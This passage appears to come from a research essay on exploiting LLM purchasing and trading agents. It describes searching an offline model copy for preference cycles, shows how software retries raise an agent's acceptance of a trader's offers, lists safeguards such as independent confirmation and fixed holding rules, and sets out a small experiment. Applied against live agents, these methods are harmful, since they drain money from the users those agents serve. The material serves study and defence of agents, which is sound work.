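A new model version had a much greater effect. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the products and prices were the same. Sampling error would normally account for about five points. The preview version slightly preferred the bottom row, and the official one clearly preferred the top. An exploiter relying on a copy of the preview version would have misjudged the official version's preferences, and running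 more queries on that copy would have reduced the sampling error without correcting the mistake.

The principal's instructions can change choices just as sharply. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices and the other influences mostly faded. An exploiter whose copy of the agent lacks that instruction could wrongly expect the live agent to pay more for a better room, when it will always take the cheaper one.

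### From a choice to a transaction

Most of these experiments end when the model chooses, but in a deployed agent more software runs between the choice and the payment. It may check the order, enforce a limit, or ask the model again. Each of these steps changes the probability that the agent accepts a trader's offer.

Retries can raise the probability that an agent accepts an offer. One model accepts an offer 55% of the time, declines 20% of the time, and gives an answer the software can't read 25% of the time. If the software asks again after unreadable answers instead of treating them as refusals, the acceptance probability rises to 73%. The effect is worse if the software also treats every refusal as a failed task and tries again, because an agent that accepts 73% of the time will accept at least once in three attempts 98% of the time.

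Requiring the agent to accept each offer a second time, independently of the first, reduces the trader's profit. In the fee model at temperature 1, the profit per offer falls from 73 cents to 53 cents at a $1 fee, and from 81 cents to 22 cents at a $3 fee, which the agent accepts only by mistake. A confirmation in the same conversation may protect the agent much less, because the model's first answer is part of its input and the model can repeat it.

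A fixed rule in the software works at any temperature. If the agent must keep a room for a day before swapping it, a trader can make at most one swap a day, however often the model accepts. Putting the rule in the prompt is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried instructions such as minimum holding periods, but their models still sometimes reversed a trade too soon.

One proposal is to have the model write a trading program instead of choosing each trade. The randomness then affects only the writing of the program, which always gives the same answer to the same data once finished. Average results at temperatures 0 and 0.7 were almost identical, although individual programs may still have differed. A principal could use the same approach for hotel rooms. If the program gives each room one score and swaps only when the new room's score minus the fee is higher than the current room's score,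 its preferences can't form a cycle, even if the model's direct answers do.

An exploiter who has only a copy of the model won't see these checks. The copy may accept a swap 73% of the time even though the live system always blocks it.

Live markets are a poor place to measure how much of an agent's result is random. Zhang and colleagues point out that a result in a live contest such as Alpha Arena, where AI models trade on real markets, comes from one period that can't be replayed. Nobody can tell from one agent's profit what an identical agent would have earned. To measure the randomness, an operator would have to run several identical agents over the same period and compare their orders before and after the software's checks.

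### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that found a preference cycle in an offline copy of an agent and then exploited it in trades with the live agent. The closest is a test by Allouah and colleagues of sellers who adapt to AI buyers. They recorded which products a shopping agent chose in 200 trials, gave the results to another model, and had it rewrite one product's description. They then ran the same 200 page layouts again. Sales rose significantly in a quarter of the cases, and one mouse pad gained 22 percentage points of market share. This shows that a seller can profit from studying an agent in advance, but the test involved only ordinary sales, with no products bought back.

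A direct test could use gift cards, which keep their value if a lap stops halfway, with the researchers supplying the money on both sides. It would need these steps:

1. Search for cycles on the copy, retest the best ones with fresh queries, and record the predicted acceptance probability and fee for each swap.
2. Set up a separate live agent with its own instructions, memory and spending limit, which the people running the search can't see.
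3. Offer the live agent whole laps within one session, to see whether it keeps one ranking throughout, and start each session with a new agent.
4. Offer swaps at the same fees around sets of three cards that the copy ranks consistently.
5. Vary the order of the options at random, so that position bias doesn't drive the results.

Comparing results with those for the consistently ranked cards separates income due to a preference cycle from income that any noisy agent would provide. Suppose the agent's logits favour accepting each swap in a three-swap cycle by 2, and a $1 fee reduces that advantage to 1. If every answer is an independent draw at temperature 1, the agent will accept all three swaps at the first attempt in 39% of laps. If its ranking is instead consistent, with the same advantage for two of the swaps and a third that reverses both, it will accept all three at the first attempt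 in about 0.4% of laps.

To test whether noise protects the agent, the researchers could run the live agent at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels and again at temperature 1. The fee model predicts $1.00 per offer at temperature zero and 73 cents at temperature 1. To test whether noise hides the cycle, they could choose some cycles after one query per pair and others after the full search. If the first group earns no more than the consistently ranked cards, while the second earns what the copy predicted, then noise hid the cycles from an exploiter that queried each pair once but not from one that ran the full search. In further sessions, the researchers could turn the agent's memory and the software's checks on and off.

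A small experiment would be enough. Measuring an acceptance rate of 73% to within five percentage points takes about 300 independent offers. With ten offers per session and a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same session, the same precision takes about 850 offers, or 85 sessions. At 1 to 5 cents per offer for an agent that uses tools, each condition would cost $8.50 to $42.50, plus the cost of the offline search and the agent's losses.
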